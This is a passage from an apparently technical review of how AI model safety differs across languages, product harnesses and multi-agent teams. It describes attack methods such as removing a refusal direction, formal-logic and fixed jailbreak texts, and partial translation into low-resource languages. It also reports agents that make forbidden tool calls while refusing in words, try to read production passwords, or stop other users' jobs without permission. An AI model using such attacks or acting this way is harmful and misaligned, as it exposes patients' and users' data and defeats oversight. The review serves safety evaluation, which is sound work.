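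Published safety results for stronger models cover fewer languages. According to *Section 8* of an online digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests. The rate differed minimally between English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language.

### One refusal mechanism, very different failure rates

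One might guess that a model learns to refuse separately in each language, and learns it badly where it has seen few examples. Experiments on open models point to something else. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a way of switching refusal on and off in English. Researchers average a model's internal states over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

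r = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

The result, r, is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. To remove it, they take each state x and subtract the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one

When the researchers removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests started to comply. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

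Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, took the refusal direction from English and removed it while open models answered 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Compliance rose in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in most languages on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding the English direction to one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, cut compliance to zero in most languages.

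These languages therefore share a refusal mechanism, but it works much better in some than in others. The failure rates below are for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation of harmful from harmless |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues think the problem starts one step earlier. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse, and outside English its internal states for harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart. The last column gives their measure of how distinct the two groups of states are, which is 1 when they are cleanly separated and around 0 when they overlap. The states for harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups.

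The table supports only part of this explanation. English has the best separation and the fewest failures. But Yoruba has better separation than German and more than twenty times the failure rate, so poor separation alone can't explain why failures are so much more common in some languages than in others.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested recognition more directly on three small open models in 18 languages. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the models' internal states. In a middle group of languages that included Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.85, even though the models often complied with the harmful requests. The internal states contained the information that a request was harmful, but this information didn't move them far enough along the refusal direction. In Yoruba and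 Zulu, the classifiers fell almost to chance in the later layers, which suggests that recognition itself had failed.

Both studies counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, which inflates the rate if many of the answers are useless. A model that barely understands Yoruba may neither refuse nor help, so poor comprehension raises the measured failure rate in this kind of test but lowers it in one that counts only usable harmful answers. Comprehension should matter less for the strongest models. On Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, four of the company's models score from 87.0% to 98.5% on general ability in Yoruba and from 94.0% to 99.2% in Swahili. A model that understands Swahili this well can give a nurse a usable harmful answer if it fails to refuse.

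Faulty translation can also change the result. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of the MultiJail requests and found noticeable problems in 11% of them, although native speakers had also made the translations. For example, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it. Such errors produced some extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier individual requests became in another language.

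Judges can misread the answers too. Zhang and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with two human evaluators almost perfectly in English but less well in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. In Swahili it agreed with them perfectly, but on only 30 answers, which the evaluators read through Google Translate. The Swahili result is therefore weak evidence that an automated judge can be trusted with the nurses' conversations.

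### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang and colleagues' main aim was to separate the influences that a single failure rate mixes together. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who have sat papers of different difficulty. The theory gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. The gap between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. Here the candidates are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response counts as correct. In the simplest version,

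chance of a safe response = σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The model's general safety is θ and the request's difficulty is β. If they are equal, the chance of a safe response is 50%. If the model's safety is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. To cover several languages, Zhang and colleagues extended the formula:

chance of a safe response = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

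- α is how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones;
- γ is how much harder the language makes it for models in general to respond safely;
- τ is how much harder this particular request becomes in this language;
- δ is the shift for this particular model in this language.

In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero. Suppose a model responds safely to a request 73% of the time in English (θ = 1, β = 0, α = 1), and a second language is slightly harder for all models (γ = 0.3). With no shift, the model responds safely 67% of the time in that language. A shift of −0.5 lowers this to 55%, and a shift of +0.8 raises it to 82%, higher than in English. The shift measures how one model's safety in one language differs from what we would expect given its general safety, the language's general difficulty and any requests that translate oddly.

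Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ leaves all the predicted chances unchanged, so the data alone can't show how much of a shared change is due to the language and how much to the models. The difference between two models' shifts in the same language is therefore more reliable than the sign of either shift.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to 1.9 million responses to the MultiJail requests in ten languages. The 61 configurations they tested came from only 16 models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones from each company, run at up to four settings for randomness. The GPT and Claude models generally had negative shifts outside English, meaning they were less safe there than the rest of the formula would predict. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

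However, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 Grok, all four DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali ones. The pattern matters little in practice for DeepSeek, since only about 3% of its responses were unsafe overall.

Grok might have looked safer in other languages because it didn't understand them. Zhang and colleagues checked for this and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of responses. After they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language. They also repeated the analysis on a second set of requests, XSafety, and again found that some models failed most in English, but eight GPT configurations joined this group and eight Grok ones dropped out. An evaluator can rely on the finding that English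 is sometimes the worst language, but not on a list of the companies whose models behave that way.

### Attacks, defences and partly translated requests

An attacker can combine a change of language with a jailbreak. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tried two attacks on six models in ten languages. One restates the request in formal logic, and the other wraps it in a fixed jailbreak text tuned to GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to 200 harmful requests for three of the models.

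| | English | Spanish | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no attack | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o, formal logic | 61.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o, fixed text | 15.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no attack | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, formal logic | 6.0 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, fixed text | 0.0 | 14.5 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 47.5 |
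| Llama-3.1-8B, no attack | 6.0 | 8.5 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, formal logic | 74.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 | 30.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed text | 94.5 | 94.0 | 90.5 | 72.5 | 81.0 |

Without an attack, the two commercial models were about equally safe in every language, while the small open model showed the same steep decline as in earlier studies. With an attack, the languages' ranking by safety changed, and it depended on both the model and the attack. Llama-3.1-8B became less safe in English than in Bengali or Swahili. When attacked with the fixed text, Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, often because it identified the text as an attack, but it gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the requests in Turkish and Swahili.

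Native speakers checked a sample of the judge's labels in the other nine languages, but Atil and colleagues had not found anyone to check the Swahili labels, so the Swahili column is the least certain. They also tested two simple defences, a protective prompt and a filter that screens responses. These could work, but their effectiveness again depended on the language and the model.

The nurses may also mix English and Swahili in one message. Zhou, Yao and colleagues divided 190 harmful requests into the instruction to the assistant and the harmful activity it concerned in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026). They translated one part into Chinese or Spanish, left the rest in English, and compared how often models refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash in both languages, and DeepSeek in Spanish, refused about 5 points less often when the harmful activity was translated than when the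 instruction was. None of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Mistral Small 4 showed a larger difference in Spanish, 13.7 points, which did survive. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the requests in every version. The part of a request that describes the harmful activity is usually longer than the instruction, so the amount of foreign text may matter more than which part is foreign.

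Chinese and Spanish are well-resourced languages, and mixing in a low-resource one can have a far greater effect on a small model. When Ifebi and colleagues translated only the harmful words into Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 82% of the requests.

### A safety instruction with opposite effects

Many products rely on written safety instructions as well as the model's training, and these instructions are often in English whatever language the users write in. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) tested how such an instruction works across languages. Each simulation put ten AI agents in a fictional residential facility where the pressure to take part in coercion grew over 15 turns. The number of agents given an English instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable ranged from none to all ten. The agents conversed in either English or Japanese, with 15 simulations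 for each combination of language and number of instructed agents.

Fukui scored each group on an index that adds inner monologue and sexual content and subtracts protective speech, so a higher score is worse. Giving the instruction to all ten agents lowered the average score from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but raised it from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. In a larger study of 16 languages, the instruction lowered the score in eight, including English, German and Russian. The score rose in the other eight, including Japanese, Dutch and Arabic, but the overall trend across those eight languages was too weak to distinguish from no effect.

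There are good reasons to doubt that the instruction made the Japanese agents more dangerous. The index is calculated from counts of keywords and of text in brackets or asterisks, which Fukui treated as inner monologue. Only the monologue count, and not sexual content or protective speech, separated the two groups of languages. When the scenario included an attempt to silence the agents, 74% of Japanese agents refused with the instruction, compared with 52% without it, although Fukui considers these refusals vague appeals to harmony. In a further test on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen3 model, the instruction again helped in English, but whether its effect reversed in Japanese depended on the model.

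None of these was a leading model in 2026, and the scenario is very different from a hospital ward. The experiment provides weaker evidence that English instructions commonly do harm in another language than that they can lose their effect there. Even a loss of effect is a problem for a supplier that has tested its safety instructions only in English conversations.

### Using an English result to predict another language

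When a model fails in English, it is worth testing the same model on the same kind of request in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues left out each of ten languages in turn and used results from the other nine to predict which responses in the omitted language would be safe. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.875, so weak models and difficult requests tend to remain so in a new language. A tester with only English results will probably predict less well than they did with nine languages.

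An individual English failure is less likely to recur in another language. With the fixed jailbreak text, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 30 of the 200 requests in English and 10 in Turkish, so at most a third of the English failures recurred in Turkish. The English failure rate may overestimate or underestimate the rate in another language. It would have been too high for Grok in Bengali and far too low for plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba.

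How well a safe result in English predicts safety in another language depends on the model, the language and whether someone is attacking the model. For plain requests to a strong commercial model, a safe English result is reasonable evidence about French or Mandarin and weaker evidence about Swahili, where the published tests are few and small. For a small open model in a low-resource language, it is almost no evidence. It is also poor evidence about attacks, even on a strong model. Under the fixed jailbreak text, Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but the judge labelled 95 of its 200 Swahili answers unsafe. The model had responded safely to all 95 of those requests in English.

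The hospital should therefore run the tester's requests in Swahili, along with versions that mix in English as the nurses do. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that translated English tests miss culturally specific harms, so Swahili speakers should write some of the requests themselves. They should also check the judge's verdicts and record useless answers separately from refusals.

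Behaviours other than refusal can also differ between languages. The Decoder reports an analysis by Anthropic in which Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, but questioned assumptions and corrected details more in English and Russian. An assistant needs to correct a nurse's dosing mistake in Swahili as well as in English, and a test that uses harmful requests won't show whether it does.

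## From the bare model to the products built on it

The nurses use the model only through a harness that their supplier has put around it, and the tester's chatbot has a different harness. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's safety as depending on the model, the harness and the environment (the files, records or websites that the agent can change). The harness determines what information reaches the model, which actions it can request and which of those requests go through. Each part of a harness can cause, prevent or hide a failure without any change to the model's weights.

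| Part of the harness | How it could cause a failure | How it could prevent or hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They tell the assistant to answer every question about a drug | They tell it to refer risky questions to a pharmacist |
| Retrieved documents | A dosing guide is out of date, or a letter contains an attacker's instructions | A current guide corrects the model's own mistake |
| Memory | An error from one shift returns in the next | Earlier messages reveal a harmful request that someone spread over several days |
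| Tools | A wrong answer becomes a wrong entry in a patient's record | The assistant has no permission to change records |
| Repeated calls to the model | Each step of a harmful task looks harmless by itself | A second call checks the first answer |
| Filters | A filter deletes a warning because it mentions an overdose | A filter blocks a harmful answer that the model still produces |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give further reasons why a bare model's answers may not predict what an agent does. A test question is usually short and states the morally important facts, while an agent may have to piece them together from emails and files. An agent can also combine many harmless-looking actions into a harmful result, and adjust its plan as it goes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider it an open empirical question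 how far a model's answers carry over to agents. Several experiments from 2026 have begun to test this by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it.

### One model in five harnesses

The chemistry experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which one harness raised GPT-5.2's harmful compliance from 2% to 72%, tested four GPT models, each on its own and inside five harnesses. They used 50 requests for ways to make a compound more dangerous. They tried the plain request, a role-play, a fixed rephrasing and an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewriting the request based on the answers it gets. A request counted as a success if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. Each cell below gives the success rate for plain requests, then for the adaptive attack.

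| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2 / 56 | 4 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 4 / 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 / 36 | 8 / 60 | 14 / 66 | 2 / 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 / 76 | 8 / 60 | 10 / 42 | 4 / 26 |
| Biomni | 24 / 76 | 14 / 56 | 8 / 50 | 4 / 28 |
| STELLA | 2 / 62 | 4 / 54 | 8 / 50 | 2 / 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 / 58 | 50 / 38 | 28 / 28 | 4 / 8 |

STELLA never raised compliance with plain requests, so a test using only those would have found no problem with it. Under the adaptive attack, however, GPT-5.5's compliance rose from 2% on its own to 54% inside STELLA.

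That 2% success rate makes the bare GPT-5.5 look more robust than it was. The fixed rephrasing succeeded on 26% of requests to the bare model, so the adaptive attack, which Lee and colleagues ran only once per request, did unusually badly against it. The choice of attack can also reverse the measured effect of CACTUS. Putting GPT-5.5 inside CACTUS lowered the rephrasing's success rate from 26% to 16% but raised the adaptive attack's from 2% to 60%. CACTUS made GPT-5.2 safer under both attacks.

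Fewer refusals seem to explain the increase in harmful answers better than improved chemistry skills do. GPT-5.2 explicitly refused 99% of plain requests on its own but only 19% inside DrugAgent. A test of 50 hard science questions doesn't support the idea that the harnesses made the models better at chemistry, so that more of their answers were useful enough to count as harmful. DrugAgent cut GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 28%, while STELLA raised it to 76% without changing the model's compliance with plain requests.

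DrugAgent also cut GPT-6 Luna's refusals of plain requests from 46% to 9%, but the judges still found very few harmful answers. If that is only because the model failed to produce usable answers, the harness has removed a safeguard, and nobody will notice until a more capable model is used in it. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on technical errors for safety.

Lee and colleagues also switched off parts of the harnesses under the adaptive attack to see which ones matter. With GPT-5.5, STELLA's rate went from 54% to 52% without its external tools and to 56% without its memory, and Biomni's rose from 56% to 60% without tools. Tools and memory therefore don't seem to explain most of the increase in these two harnesses. The instructions and the way the harness divides up the work remain possible causes, but they didn't test these separately. The tests they did run are hard to interpret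 because the parts depend on one another. For example, STELLA needs its code interpreter to deliver a final answer, so they had to leave it on.

With 50 requests, each one accounts for 2 percentage points, and a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. All the requests concern one field, GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, and no chemist checked whether they would work. These limitations could not plausibly explain the jump from 2% to 72%. The 72% figure depends on allowing three attempts, but the share of individual answers that were harmful also rose, from 1.3% to 50%.

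### Refusing in words and acting through tools

An agent with tools can also refuse a request in its reply and carry it out anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested for this by giving six models simulated tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, then sending them requests for sensitive records, most with a jailbreak added. They compared a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) with one that told the model to check that each action was authorised and one that encouraged it to use tools before replying. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model made no forbidden tool call.

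| | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

All six models sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their written reply. Even with the safety prompt, this happened in 219 runs, or about one in twenty. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them. A tester who read only the replies would have recorded all 266 runs as safe.

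These cases may not all be contradictions. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, which came after the tool calls, so a model might have opened the records, realised what they were and then declined to pass them on. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira doubt that these models were just exploring, but one call followed by a refusal would also fit a change of mind. In a hospital, opening a patient's record without authorisation is a breach whether or not the model changed its mind, though the two cases may need different remedies.

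Much of the difference between the models comes from how often they use tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This suggests that Claude's advantage might disappear in a product that needs constant tool use. But not calling tools may be how Claude refuses. It largely kept doing so under the tool-encouraging prompt, where its score fell only from 80% to 74%.

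Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the agents with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details. With the neutral prompt, the software cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak and decided not to go along with it, but then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. The controls did stop it, but the same behaviour in a product without them would have exposed the passwords and keys.

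Every model in that experiment had tools, so the experiment can't show what adding them does. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same banking requests with and without a tool for transferring money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum. Llama never recommended breaking the rules without the tool, but with it, Llama broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request described the transfer. Mistral did so in 0% to 76% of runs with the tool. Without it, Mistral recommended a violation in up to 18% of runs on some types of request, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models.

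The two conditions measure different things, because a model without the tool can give bad advice but cannot act on it. The comparison shows that good advice from these models does not reliably predict how they will act. It is weaker evidence that the tool made them less willing to follow rules. Yu and colleagues also compare the rates of attempted and completed violations on one type of request, which were 82% and 41%. They take the gap as evidence that blocking hides misbehaviour. But the software seems to have blocked violations in 50 of the 100 runs and allowed them in the other 50, which would by itself make the completed rate half the attempted rate.

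### What the agent has already done and read

A tester usually starts a new session for each attack, while a nurse may have been using the assistant for hours. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested whether this matters by giving seven open models the same 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks, such as listing files or checking a balance. All seven were safer after 20 tasks than at the start. The share of requests handled safely rose from 83% to 92% for the largest Gemma model and from 6% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's share rose 33 points after a single task. A safety instruction made the models safer throughout, but they were still less safe at the start than after ordinary tasks.

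To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation with other text or left them blank. The ordinary requests generally mattered more than the model's answers to them. Sun and colleagues suggest that these requests bring out a more cautious "agent persona", but they didn't test this explanation directly. After a real history of tasks, the models' scores on two tests of legitimate tool use changed by no more than 8 points, so the models weren't safer simply because they did less.

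An assistant built on models like these fails less often in the middle of a shift than fresh-session tests suggest, but an attacker can also open a fresh session. Sun and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, so the pattern may not apply to the hospital's assistant.

Earlier tasks in a conversation can also make an agent less careful. In the office scenarios that Bisconti and colleagues wrote, a user asks for some harmless file edits and later requests a change that weakens a safeguard, such as removing human approval from a release process. Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful request came between the third and tenth turns than when it came first. One likely reason this result differs from Sun and colleagues' is that the harmless edits led up to the harmful request, while the ordinary tasks in Sun and colleagues' study were unrelated to it. Bisconti and colleagues also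 used different scenarios for early and late requests, which may explain some of the higher success rate for later requests. Sun and colleagues repeated the same requests at every point, so their study is better evidence about timing alone.

The standing context a model is given also affects how often it fails. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) tested agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent worked with a poor context (a vague role and badly described tools), a structured one (a clear role, well-described tools and reference material) or a hardened one, which added rules on refusing, escalating and confirming risky actions. Across 300 conversations of 25 turns, the average number of critical failures per conversation was 4.11 with the poor context, 1.33 with the structured one and 1.56 with the hardened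 one. Adding safety rules to an already clear context therefore brought no visible benefit.

Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software graded both the contexts and the agents. The drop from 4.11 is large enough to take seriously, but the rise to 1.56 could be chance. Bousetouane also claims that particular improvements predict particular behaviours, for instance that better reference material goes with fewer invented facts (a correlation of 0.63). The structured context made all these improvements at once, so the correlations can't show which one was responsible.

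### Failures that appear only among several agents

A product may contain several agents, and a team can fail at something that one of its members would have handled alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average came to $1,445. The agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

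Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second task involved a news recommender, where limiting misinformation conflicted with attracting readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its gap on one task would have predicted its gap on the other.

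In the sepsis task, team members tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents led teams by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility, where people in a group each leave a problem to someone else. However, the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

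Code reviews and a group chat didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a shared safety document. If these failures came only from how each agent weighs safety against cost, changing the division of work probably wouldn't have helped so much.

Agents that work for different people can fail in further ways. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, agents tried to get patients urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, the coordinator succeeded for 93% of patients and the team for 57% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 85% and 70% with Claude Opus 5.

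Missing information explained only some of these failures. For 80% of the patients the Opus 5 team failed in this way, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The model was capable of the task, but the original set-up didn't get the team to do it. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what it heard from other callers and book before ending the call raised the team's success across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

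When users' agents shared a food order or a booking and failed to honour a user's special request, the cause was often the way the product delivered messages, a fault that no test of the bare model could have found. In 94% to 99% of the runs in which a team completed an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it. But that agent had received the message only 47% to 67% of the time, because it could check out before the system delivered its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read everything, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the episodes without that change.

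The agents' behaviour still depended on the underlying model. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, those built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work overall, so a test that scored only the group's output would have favoured the agents that overrode other users.

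A group can do badly even when every agent's choice looks reasonable. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In some groups, every agent received the same random number as part of its input, while in others each agent received a different one. Taken together, the groups in each arrangement received the same numbers and prompts, and two of the models chose each service at nearly the same rate in both arrangements. But groups whose members shared a number left more capacity unused, presumably because their members tended to make the same choice. Examining the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because it came from how their choices combined.

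### Separating the model's failures from the product's

Some failures recur when the same model is used in a different product. Bisconti and colleagues ran their office scenarios in several harnesses, starting with a basic one that only let the model list, read and write files. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the unsafe change in 93% of cases there and 91% in each of two fuller harnesses. If these harnesses ran the same scenarios, the basic harness and each fuller one must have had failures in common on at least 84% of them. GLM 5.1's rate was also steady, at between 21% and 23%, but at rates that low the model could have failed on entirely different scenarios in each harness.

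These harnesses all let the model edit files, whereas Lee and colleagues compared agents with a bare model. That may be one reason the rates changed less here. The exception was GPT-5.3 Codex, whose rate fell from 23% in the basic harness to 4% inside OpenAI's Codex. But it also stopped making most of the harmless edits that users asked for, so its rate fell mainly because it did very little.

To find out where a failure comes from, an evaluator has to keep the model fixed and change the harness. If the hospital's assistant gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests, the supplier should send the same 100 to the bare model, in Swahili and with the same number of attempts. If the bare model fails on the same 20, other products built on it are at risk too. If it refuses them all, something in the harness is contributing, and the supplier can change one part at a time to look for it. The bare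 model may also fail on requests that the assistant handled safely. The harness is blocking or correcting those failures, so they could come back when the supplier changes the harness.

A bare model can't alter a patient's record or leave a colleague's message unread, so tests for failures like these must compare the product with the same model in a minimal harness, or with a single agent if the product is a team of agents. The supplier should log attempted actions as well as completed ones, and check that the agent still does its ordinary work.

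Some failures depend on the combination of model and harness. DrugAgent greatly raised GPT-5.2's compliance with plain requests but left GPT-6 Luna's unchanged. A supplier who tested DrugAgent only with GPT-6 Luna, or GPT-5.2 only on its own, would have missed the problem. The supplier therefore has to compare the model with and without the harness again whenever it replaces either one.

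## Whether one kind of failure signals others in the same model

The tester found one kind of failure, a chatbot that explained how to misuse a medicine. The hospital also worries that its assistant might reveal a patient's record, agree with a nurse who has the dose wrong, or cover up its own mistake. If these failures have a common cause in the model, the tester's finding is evidence that the others are more likely, but if their causes are separate, the hospital can learn little about the others from it.

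Some researchers compare many models to see whether those that do badly on one behaviour also do badly on others. Others train a single model to behave badly in one narrow way, then look for changes in its other behaviour.

### The case for a general factor

Suppose an evaluator scores many models on many behaviours, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour. If the scores are correlated across behaviours, so that the models that deceive users most also leak the most data, a single number per model would reproduce much of the table. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small set of such numbers, called factors, that accounts for most of the pattern in the scores. Psychologists use it on mental tests, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. A factor only summarises correlations, so finding one doesn't prove that anything inside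 a model corresponds to it.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, ranging from protecting privacy to accepting shutdown. Their 904 scenarios put models under pressure, for instance with conflicting instructions or a user who keeps insisting. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each response from 1 to 5. More than 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54.

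They then used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. It puts the 37 behaviours on a common scale, so that each contributes one unit of variation. The first component accounted for 22.3 of the 37 units, or 60%, and the second for only 8%. In random data of the same size, the largest component would rarely exceed 5.3 units, so chance can't explain the result.

Self-preservation was the one exception, with a slightly negative link to the first component (−0.11). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But if a high score meant good behaviour here, as it did in their general grading scale, the negative link would suggest that better models are more inclined to do so. With 24 models, a value so close to zero is weak evidence of any relationship.

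The main result calls for caution because the study had fewer models than behaviours, and many of the models were closely related, including four from Alibaba and four from Google. One judge also graded everything, so any bias towards a model's style could have improved that model's scores on every behaviour.

Differences in general capability may also explain why the failures are correlated. Among the 19 models with a capability score, that score correlated at 0.72 with the general factor. If capability affects each behaviour only through that factor, the average correlation between behaviours would fall from 0.54 to roughly 0.35 among equally capable models. The remaining correlation may exist because developers who train hard against one failure usually train hard against the others. In that case, the hospital could still use one failure to predict another, but a developer could not expect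 fixing one to fix the other.

### Three factors instead of one

A single factor did less well in a study of more than five times as many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, using the exam-scoring method that Zhang and colleagues applied to multilingual refusals. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

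| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | Three sets of harmful requests and, in the opposite direction, one set of harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions |

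Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. If that holds for the hospital's model, its willingness to explain how to misuse a medicine does not predict whether it tells nurses the truth. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model with one of these failures is less likely to have the other. The tester's finding is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will not turn away a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses.

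Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly choose between two factors and three. The third factor looks the least secure, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by searching answers for set phrases, and that scoring method may be part of what they have in common. The second factor's name is only approximate, since Do-Not-Answer mostly tests refusal.

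Differences in grading may explain part of the disagreement with Petrova and Burden. They gave their top mark only to responses that were both helpful and appropriate, so a model couldn't earn it by refusing everything. A model can earn the top score that way on most refusal benchmarks, and a second benchmark then penalises it for refusing.

### How much a single safety score can tell you

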